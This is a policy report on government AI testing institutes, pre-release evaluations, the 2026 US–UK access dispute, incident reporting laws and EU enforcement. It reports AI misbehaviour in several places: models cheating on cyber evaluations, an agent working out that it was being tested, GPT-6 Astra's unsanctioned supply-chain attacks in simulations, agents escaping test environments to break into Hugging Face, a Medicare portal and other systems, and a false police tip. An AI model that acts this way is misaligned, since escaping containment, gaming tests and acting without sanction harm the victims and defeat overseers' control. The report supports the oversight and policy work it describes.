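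The AI Office, part of the European Commission, had more than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers, economists and technical specialists. Article 92 of the AI Act lets it test a general-purpose model if a company's documents aren't enough to show whether the company is complying, or if officials need to investigate a systemic risk. Officials can require access through the developer's programming interface or to the source code, appoint outside experts to run the test, and fine a company that refuses access. They must give reasons for requesting access and set a deadline. A scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers, advises the office, and a warning from the panel can lead to a test.

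| Body | Created | Where it sits | Can it insist on testing a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 2023 | Government department | No |
| US CAISSI | 2023 | NIST, in the Commerce Department | No |
| EU AI Office | 2024 | European Commission | Yes, since August 2026 |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Government IT agency | No |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | 2024 | University research centre | No |
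| South Korea AI Safety Institute | 2024 | State-funded research institute | No |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Industry department | No |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | 2025 | Network of research institutions | No |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | Announced 2025 | Industry department | No |

The smaller institutes have too little money to test every major model, even if developers offered them all. Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for its institute, and Australia about A$30 million over four. South Korea's AI Basic Act gives its institute a basis in law, which the British one lacks, but developers send their risk assessments to the science minister rather than to the institute.

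Singapore's institute has concentrated on research and bringing scientists together. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) sets out principles for testing and running AI systems, one of which is that people should be able to interrupt the systems. Researchers from Berkeley and from Tsinghua University in Beijing sat on its steering committee. This kind of work needs no access to unreleased models, so it may suit a small institute better than copying the British one.

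### A test before release, step by step

Suppose that Fernhill, the invented developer, lets a government institute test its next frontier model before release.

The institute and the developer first sign an agreement about what the testers may see and whom they may tell. In May 2026 the American centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier ones to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies may take part. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

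Fernhill then gives the testers access, often to a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. If the ordinary version refuses to write an attack on a power station, the testers can't tell whether it lacks the ability or its safeguards blocked the answer. The difference matters because a criminal might find a way round the safeguards. So the testers measure the model's abilities without safeguards and separately try to break the safeguards on the version that Fernhill plans to sell.

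The tests range from exam questions to long simulations in which the model works by itself as an agent. Three problems can distort the results:

- A limit on computing power can hide an ability. The AI Security Institute found that agents could solve harder tasks when testers let them use more of it.
- Models cheat. In July 2026 the institute reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.
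- A model may work out where it is. The institute put an AI agent in a sealed test environment, and the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was.

Testers therefore have to read what the model did as well as its score. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist interviewed by the Associated Press, gives the example of an agent that books the right flight but makes a serious mistake in the process. A test that checks only the booking would count this as a success.

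Testing can also cause harm. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, agents run by the British institute took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident, traced part of it to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, and changed the security of its test environment. A government that wants to test dangerous models needs staff who can contain them. This is another reason an institute with a few million dollars a year should be careful about what it takes on.

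The testers then report privately to Fernhill, which can fix or ignore what they found. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the British institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release testing.

The last step, publication, is optional. In late 2024 the British and American institutes published joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and the British institute has since published its own results on several leading models. But ministers told Parliament that it had tested many more, over 30 by October 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. When an MP asked in January 2026 whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had all given the institute early access to their newest models, the AI minister replied that the government "does not give a running commentary", according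 to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A minister later told the Commons that the institute had engaged with every frontier company before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Without a list of tests, the public can't check that claim or notice when a company stops cooperating.

Published results can still be useful to people without access to the model. A week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, UK ministers warned business leaders in the government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026) that the threat to their companies was changing. They cited the institute's finding that the model was much better at cyberattacks than other models.

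### What the tests have found

#### Britain's trends report

The British institute's first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, drew on two years of testing. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a press release from the science and technology department, gives the main figures:

| Ability | Earlier result | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|
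| Cyber tasks at apprentice level | Under 9% solved (2023) | About 50% solved |
| Cyber tasks at expert level | None completed | First one completed |
| Software tasks that take a person an hour | Under 5% completed (two years earlier) | Over 40% completed |
| Time the institute's experts needed to find a general way round a model's safeguards | Minutes | Several hours, on a later model |

The last row shows a roughly 40-fold increase, equivalent to going from ten minutes to almost seven hours. That is progress, and it would put off a casual user. But a criminal group could easily spend seven hours, and the institute found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. The models also did better than PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge, and helped untrained people do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise have done. The laboratory result matters more for biological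 weapons, because someone who knows the theory may still fail in the lab.

DSIT stressed that the institute had measured models' abilities in controlled tests, not real-world risk. A model that solves half the apprentice-level tasks in a test would not necessarily succeed in half its attacks on real companies, which have staff watching for intruders.

Some of the figures soon went out of date. The institute had estimated that the length of some cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling about every eight months. By the spring of 2026 it had found that the doubling was getting faster and that recent models had exceeded the earlier trends. In July it estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

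The institute has also begun to test what models do without being told to. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than the company's earlier models. An attacker does this by tampering with software that others rely on, instead of breaking into their systems directly. Nine months earlier, DSIT had said that no model in the institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour.

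#### American tests of Chinese models

The American centre's main published results in 2026 concern Chinese models. It needed no permission for these tests, because the models were public.

In April it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering cyberattacks, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Some of the results in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) were:

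| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics competition (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 97% | 100% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 96% |
| Translating programs between languages (PortBench, not public) | 44% | 78% |
| Cyber challenges (built by the centre) | 32% | 71% |

To combine the results, the centre used a method from educational testing. Each model has an ability and each task has a difficulty, and the two are related by a formula:

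chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

The centre estimated the model abilities and task difficulties that best fitted all the results. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The centre then converted the abilities to a scale on which each extra 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving.

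The centre concluded that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind the frontier. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen to report, it seemed only about two months behind. The centre had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science questions to check that it was running the model properly. These precautions help answer the suspicion that an American agency with a mandate to ensure American dominance would want a bigger gap. The centre also reported that DeepSeek's model cost less to use than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks. The difference between the eight-month and two-month estimates is a good argument for governments having private tests, because a developer can't train its model on them or leave them out when the results are bad.

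The centre's later test of a model by the Chinese company Z.ai found a smaller gap. According to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model, released in June 2026, had cyber abilities similar to those of an American model from February. Its safeguards did not stop users from developing cyberattacks, and they blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models' safeguards did. Better safeguards would have had a limited effect, because anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can get round them.

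#### A joint test of Kimi K3

In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published preliminary results on 23 July, a week after the model's release and shortly before Moonshot planned to make the weights available for download.

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a test using 41 recent weaknesses in V8, the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome was a model running its own code on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 weaknesses.

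In the other test, models attacked a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models did so in six and seven. With only ten attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to over 40%. The network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

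Even so, companies learned from the result, a few days in advance, that a model capable of breaking into a small, badly defended network would soon be free to download, though neither government gained a way to prevent this.

### The 2026 access dispute

In June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that the British institute was one of only a handful of organisations to have had access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Trump administration was tightening control of such models at the time, and at one point blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest ones to any foreign national.

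Anthropic then did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, saying the model was available only to certain American organisations. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month the company had declined to submit a model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a September letter to a parliamentary committee. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes his reassurance that "trusted relationships" let the institute test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps". He pointed out that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release.

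On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) notes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Asked why the administration could make such a request, the official said, "Because they're American companies". The official also said this was the policy for every new frontier model.

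A British official confirmed the report the next day. The news was embarrassing for Andy Burnham, who had met Trump at the United Nations that week and was proposing a leading international role for the institute. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that British officials played down the effect and insisted that the two governments were working closely together.

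The administration had a reasonable security argument. If a model can find unknown weaknesses in software, each extra organisation with early access adds to the risk that someone could steal or misuse it, and American agencies would want to repair their own systems first. But the institute might have found weaknesses that American testers missed, and British hospitals and banks run much of the same software. A short American head start would have addressed most of the security concern. The published reports gave no time limit for the American review, so the institute couldn't know whether it would wait days or months.

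On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed the next day that testing had resumed, including on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Tech.eu reported him as saying that this followed work with developers and the US government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days from Politico's report until access was restored. The delay was longer for at least one model, because Anthropic had held back Mythos 5.1 before Politico's report.

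#### Would a law have helped?

The institute had always depended on developers' consent, and the dispute showed that it also depended on the consent of the government where those developers are based. Nothing in the reports suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic wanted to end British testing. The White House made a request rather than issuing a legal order, but companies with federal contracts would find such a request hard to refuse.

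The Commons business committee wants the institute to have a statutory power to obtain access to models, which ministers have repeatedly avoided granting. When asked about it in July 2025, a minister said existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). In early December 2026, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, suggested that developers must allow independent testing. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, replied in an interview that Britain could lose access to the models altogether if it forced developers to do so by law. Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* quotes his view that having "no one to regulate" would be just as bad as having no regulation.

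Reynolds is right that a British law can't reach a model that its developer keeps in the United States. Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations, so even the EU's AI Office, despite its powers, would have struggled to demand access. His argument is weaker for models that companies sell in Britain. A developer would have to give up its British customers to avoid testing those, and the EU's larger market gives developers an even stronger reason to comply there. Britain also lost access in September without having passed any law, so voluntary cooperation did not prevent the loss that Reynolds fears.

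A law might therefore help Britain against a reluctant developer but not against the White House. To secure access there, Britain would need an agreement between governments, such as one guaranteeing British testers access within a fixed number of days of an American review. The partnership on joint testing and shared access that the two countries' institutes signed in April 2024 did not prevent the dispute.

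Governments can also gain access to models as customers. NIST has agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys for US federal agencies, to help evaluate AI products before purchase. A developer that refused such a test could lose the sale. This works well for products that officials want to use, but not for a dangerous model that no agency plans to buy.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the British institute should rely less on early access to models. They say it could help the government set requirements for private testing firms, with the national accreditation service certifying the firms, and develop ways to verify what AI companies and their agents are doing. These are sensible uses of its expertise, but the private firms would also need access to models, and developers can refuse them just as easily as they can refuse the institute.

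### The international network

Ten members, including the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Singapore, Australia and Kenya, have formed a network of institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the British institute took over as coordinator, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), a record of a Commons debate. The network dropped "safety" from its name, as the British and American institutes had already done. The new name describes what the members can agree on, since governments can agree on how to run a test even when they disagree about regulation.

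In a joint exercise published in July 2025, the network's members tried out their methods by testing AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. Such exercises can show whether two teams get different results because they set up the model differently, or because a test works less well in another language. The network has also published recommended practices and open questions for evaluations. It met again in Seoul in July 2026.

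Shared software may have done as much as the meetings to make results comparable. The British institute gives away its testing tool, Inspect, and the American centre used it for parts of its DeepSeek evaluation. A small institute can build on Inspect instead of writing its own software, though a flaw in a shared tool would affect the results of every institute that uses it.

The network can't give its members access to models. The White House made its request in September even though the US was a member, and the network doesn't require members to share their test results. Countries have made separate agreements for closer cooperation, as Britain did with Australia and Germany in 2026. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 10 Downing Street announced that Burnham would open the institute's expertise to other countries, and that it would publish proposed international standards before the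 next G20 meeting. Access to the institute's expertise could help governments that have no testers of their own, if developers let the institute share what it learns.

### Independence from companies and from ministers

The British institute needs developers' consent to test their models, but its publications are some evidence that this has not made it timid towards them. It reported GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks four days after the news that the White House had asked OpenAI to withhold new models, when the institute badly needed the company's goodwill. It has also published ways to break the strongest safeguards. But outsiders see only what it publishes, so they can't tell whether it has softened or left out other findings.

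Developers sometimes want a strong government tester. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support. A company may welcome a respected government laboratory that finds problems before customers do and also tests its rivals.

Politicians have so far done more visible damage to the American centre. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been acting director since. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president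 could bring the centre more influence and money.

The centre has not stopped publishing entirely. NIST has since issued its guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing, and is taking comments until February 2027 on how to measure whether AI helps people do dangerous things they otherwise couldn't. A test result that names an American company's model might cause embarrassment, but guidance of this kind does not.

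British ministers have interfered less openly, but the institute is part of their department, and they answer for it in Parliament. MPs have found the institute hard to question. Liam Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete that his committee had asked in July for a meeting and waited almost two months for a proposed date, which fell in a parliamentary recess. In late November Burnham made the welcome decision to ask the institute to publish a letter briefing him on the growing risks, but publication depended on his choosing to do so.

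Independence from ministers is, in theory, the easier problem to solve. A legislature could give an institute its own budget, appoint its director for a fixed term, and require it to publish a summary of every test after a set delay. The British government was reportedly planning part of this. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* described a bill that would move the government's AI institute to arm's length from ministers, but the bill never appeared. Ministers have little incentive to pass such a law, since it would free a public body to contradict them about a technology they are relying on for economic growth.

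Independence from companies is harder because testers need a right of access to the models, which a government can easily enforce only if it has a large market or the developers are on its territory. The United States has both, but its centre still tests models with the developers' consent. The EU has the market and the legal power, but its AI Office is both tester and regulator, so a developer that shows it a dangerous result may be supplying evidence for a fine. Under the business committee's proposal, a separate British regulator would take on the second job, and ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable. Developers might then speak more freely to the testers, but only if the law also said which of the institute's findings the regulator could use against them.

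## Responding to incidents: reporting duties, fines and the 2026 break-ins by AI agents

Government testers see only some models, usually for a few weeks before release. If something goes wrong at any other time, officials mostly depend on the company to tell them. A reporting duty specifies which events a developer must report, to whom and how quickly, and fines give the developer a reason to comply. These duties had an early test in the summer of 2026, when AI agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems.

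### The duties on paper

| | What a frontier developer must report | To whom | How fast | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Serious incidents involving models with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; two to fifteen days under the code of practice | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
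| New York (from January 2027) | Much the same incidents as California | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| South Korea | Results of its risk assessment and incident monitoring | Science minister | No deadline for a particular incident | 30 million won (about US$21,000), after a grace period |
| UK | Nothing specific to AI | – | – | – |
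| US federal | Nothing specific to AI | – | – | – |

Under the EU's AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads to a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. A break-in that exposes a company's database might cause none of these, but the code of practice also covers serious cybersecurity breaches for companies that sign it. Once a signatory learns that its model was involved, it has two days to report disrupted infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

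California's list of reportable incidents is narrower. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), it covers deaths or injuries that follow from a stolen model or a loss of control, any harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its own developer to get round safety controls. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Every frontier developer must report these incidents, but the state can fine only the large ones for not reporting.

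The EU has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems. From December 2027, it should cover the CV sorter made by Fernhill, the invented developer. If Fernhill then learned that the tool had broken discrimination law, it would have 15 days to tell a national authority. None of the American frontier laws would require such a report.

Developers have no general legal duty in Britain, or under US federal law, to report that their models have misbehaved. Older laws may require the victim to report instead. British data protection law, for example, normally gives an organisation that loses control of personal data 72 hours to tell the regulator, but the organisation can only report a loss it has noticed.

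### What a fine could cost

Suppose Fernhill has a worldwide turnover of €50 billion. The EU's ceiling for model providers, which WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives as the higher of 3% and €15 million, would then be:

0.03 × €50 billion = €1.5 billion

The table sets other ceilings beside it, at about $1.15 to the euro.

| Rule | Highest fine for Fernhill | Time Fernhill takes to earn it |
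|---|---|---|
| EU, banned practices (7%) | €3.5 billion | 26 days |
| EU, duties on model providers (3%) | €1.5 billion | 11 days |
| EU, misleading a national authority about an AI system (1%) | €500 million | Under 4 days |
| New York, later violations | About €2.6 million | Under half an hour |
| California, each violation | About €0.9 million | 9 minutes |
| South Korea | About €18,000 | 12 seconds |

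Some press reports on the break-ins, such as Anews' *EU tech chief says bloc well equipped to fend off rogue AI* (2026), mention fines of up to 7% of turnover. That limit applies to banned practices, not to a developer that manages a model's risks badly. Such a developer can be fined up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

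The EU's €1.5 billion ceiling is about 1,700 times California's maximum fine. The difference affects whether a company gains financially by hiding an incident. Suppose reporting a break-in would cost Fernhill €20 million in lost contracts, and officials would have a one in ten chance of finding out if it kept quiet. At the EU's ceiling, the expected fine for silence is €150 million, so Fernhill would lose less by reporting. At California's, it is less than €90,000, so Fernhill would need another reason to report, such as protecting its reputation or avoiding a lawsuit.

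Actual fines may be much lower than these ceilings. The Commission has to consider how serious a breach was and how long it lasted. By early December 2026, it had not announced a fine against any model provider. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing a request for information is also punishable in itself, and according to Mondaq the 3% ceiling applies both to refusals and to misleading answers. Fernhill could therefore face the same maximum fine for concealing its logs as for the poor security they recorded.

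### The break-ins and when they came to light

| Developer | What its agents entered | When | When officials heard | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A Medicare data portal in Australia | June 2026 | September | September |
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | Mid-July 2026 | The European Commission, before publication | July |
| Anthropic | Systems of three organisations | During tests before the end of July | The European Commission, before publication | 30 July |

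The Hugging Face agent ran on two OpenAI models and had left a closed test environment, according to Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). It reached the company's production database, which its live service uses. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this was still the most serious unexpected behaviour the company had seen.

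*FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had also unexpectedly visited American government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, though OpenAI said they saw only public information. In October one of Anthropic's models sent the police in Philadelphia a false tip about a murder. In a speech that month Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

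OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the July cases before going public, according to an official quoted in CNA's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Australia's government did not hear about them until September, Information Age reported.

A strict reporting deadline might not have helped Australia much, because deadlines generally start when the developer finds out about an incident. Neal Swaelens, the head of a security company, told Infosecurity Magazine that the Medicare break-in "took months to be detected and disclosed". Suppose a developer's agent enters an insurer's database on 1 June and the developer first notices on 1 September. Under the EU's code, the developer would have until 6 September to report. New York's 72 hours would run out on 4 September and California's 15 days on 16 September, if the incident qualified under those states' laws.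 The developer could meet all three deadlines, and the insurer would still have been exposed for three months. Swaelens therefore argues that mandatory reporting must come with a duty to monitor agents as they run.

### The EU's first enforcement steps

The AI Office could not yet fine anyone when OpenAI's agent attacked Hugging Face, because its enforcement powers began about two weeks later, on 2 August 2026. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence" and described Europe's response as silence, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. Calling it silence was a little unfair, because officials confirmed on 31 July that they were talking to both companies and might follow up formally.

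The AI Office was also short of specialists. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported earlier in the year that 40 people there worked on AI safety. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported on 31 July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies and that the Commission had opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. An employee may be the only person outside management who knows about an incident, so the channel could matter as much as the extra staff.

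#### The August requests

The office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, most likely on 24 August. Mätzler gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and as a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, he was well placed to know when the letters arrived. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, an odd day for officials to send formal letters. Virkkunen wrote about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, so the public probably learned of them on the 29th or 30th. A Commission spokesman confirmed on 1 September that more than 30 companies had received them.

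Many of the questions concerned copyright and training data. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55, which requires them to manage severe risks. The office asked about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, adds that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. These were general questions for the leading developers, including Chinese ones, not yet an enquiry into particular break-ins.

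The letters were headed "Simple request for information", and it is not entirely clear how binding they were. According to Mondaq, a company need not answer a simple request about an AI system, but can be fined if it answers and misleads officials. But Mondaq describes requests to model providers as binding.

#### The October requests

Virkkunen first named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients on 9 October, in an interview covered in dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). It is unclear from that report whether she meant the August letters or new ones. Bloomberg dates the questions about the break-ins to October, and its sources say the Commission wanted more detail and asked whether the attacks had affected any EU-based organisation. The two accounts are consistent if both companies received the general questions in August and specific ones in October.

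According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the office had first relied on documents the companies volunteered and judged them insufficient. This matches the general method of the European Commission, which calls informal talks on compliance its first tool of choice and uses formal powers when talks don't produce enough.

Officials also consulted the office's scientific advisory panel. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page records a special meeting on 9 October about losses of control, how well people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself. The experts warned that leading developers were building more powerful models with inadequate security, and that many incidents might go unreported. If they are right about unreported incidents, the cases the office is examining come from the more open companies.

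Both companies replied. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against them, possibly that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that officials had asked for information and were assessing the answers. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported no change two days later. Formal proceedings would not mean that either company had broken the law, but they could annoy President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

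### Does the AI Act cover a model that is still being tested?

The Commission has to show that the Act applied to the break-ins before it can fine either company over them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents this as the main legal question in the case. The agents escaped during the companies' own tests, and Article 2 excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service.

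#### The narrow reading

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks that its drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to say a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes by accident.

The Act's wording supports him well. Article 2's exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, and OpenAI did not plan a trial on Hugging Face. The exclusion is also sensible, because developers have to be able to find out whether a model is dangerous before they decide whether to sell it.

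#### The wider reading

A Commission official, also speaking to Euronews, accepted that the office would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that it becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the case to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Article 55 supports this side because it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models, and an escape during a test is a risk that stems from development. At least one duty begins before release, which is to notify the Commission of a model that will be among the most advanced. Virkkunen has also said that the Act covers a model's "whole life cycle".

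Scannell's side can answer that Article 55 binds the *provider* of a model, and a company becomes a provider by putting the model on the market. On this reading, the word "development" requires a company selling a model to deal also with dangers that arose while the company was building it, such as tampered training data, but it would not regulate every experiment on an unreleased model.

#### Where the case may turn

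The narrow reading fits the text better for a model that has never been on sale, because the exclusion has no exception for tests that affect the EU market. The official's reading would also give odd results. The Act would apply if Fernhill's agent escaped from a test in California and attacked a hospital in Lyon, but not if it attacked one in Toronto, though Fernhill would have been equally careless.

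The Commission has a stronger case if it does not have to rely on the escape alone. The exclusion ends once a model is on the market, so it matters which models the agents ran on. The OpenAI agent used two models, and ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* lists four versions of Claude among the models that broke into outside systems. If any of these was already on sale in the EU at the time, its developer could not easily call the test a purely pre-market activity.

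Bloomberg's sources suggest that the office could instead treat the break-ins as a failure of risk assessment. Both companies sell other models with systemic risk and have signed the code of practice, so the office could ask whether their procedures for those models are adequate and use the break-ins as evidence that they are not. A company could object to a fine for something that happened in July, before the Commission could impose fines, but it would be harder to object to a fine for procedures that were still poor in September.

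The EU's Court of Justice may eventually have to decide between the two readings. If the narrow reading wins, the AI Office could do little about an agent that escapes from a test until its developer releases the model, although ordinary laws against hacking would still apply. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the break-ins before the public knew, at a time when it could not fine them. If the wider reading wins, other developers might be slower to report incidents after seeing both companies face formal proceedings. A signatory would still have its five-day reporting deadline, but only if the Act covers such incidents.

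### Britain's October plans

AI minister Kanishka Narayan set out the British response in a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October. He said it was "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain would suffer an attack like the one on Medicare. He also said the government would legislate wherever necessary.

Most of the firm commitments concerned the government's own computers. Narayan and two other ministers would lead an effort to use frontier models to find weaknesses in them before attackers did. Two pilot schemes had already helped identify and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses. The government's monitoring service had cut the time to repair a known weakness from 50 days to eight. Officials would also work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute on ways to contain an out-of-control AI agent. These measures should limit the damage from a break-in, whoever causes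 it, without requiring a new law.

Narayan was vaguer about reporting. He wanted to use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, to deal with serious AI incidents and near misses. Infosecurity Magazine took this as a promise to amend the bill, but ITPro said the government was still looking at how to do it. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, told ITPro that the speech contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

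The bill is an awkward place for a duty on developers because it updates 2018 regulations on the security of essential services. According to the government's statement to the UK Parliament, it covers services whose disruption would affect daily life, such as the NHS, transport and energy, and extends to data centres and some suppliers. As introduced, it gives them 24 hours to notify their regulator of a serious incident and 72 hours to send a fuller report. Narayan confirmed in a written answer in March, published on Parallel Parliament, that the bill was meant to make providers of essential services report more kinds of harmful cyber incident. AI failures would count if they met the bill's general threshold.

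If Fernhill's agent disrupted an NHS hospital, the hospital might therefore have to report the attack, but Fernhill would not. If the agent broke into a British software company that isn't on the list, possibly nobody would have to report it under the bill. Polo fears that any new duty to report AI incidents would also apply only to the victims. Hospitals should report attacks, but a hospital sees only an intruder. Fernhill can tell from its logs that the intruder was its own agent, how it got out and where else it went. Only Fernhill would know about a near miss, in which an agent gets out of its test environment and Fernhill stops it before it reaches anyone.

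To cover such cases, ministers would have to put a reporting duty on developers, most of which are based abroad, and define "frontier", "incident" and "near miss" in a bill that Parliament has already partly considered. Andy Burnham said on 30 November that developers should report incidents, which suggests that he wants such a duty, but his statement did not create one.

### The United States: investigations under general laws

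SB 53, California's frontier AI law, had been in force for half a year when OpenAI's agent attacked Hugging Face, a company with offices in the US. No mandatory report followed. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below the $1 billion in the law's definition of a catastrophe. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, said Newsom should have signed the stricter bill.

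Developers may have reported other incidents under SB 53 without the public knowing. The law exempts the reports from public records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. Even if New York's law had been in force, it probably would not have covered the attack either, because it uses California's definitions.

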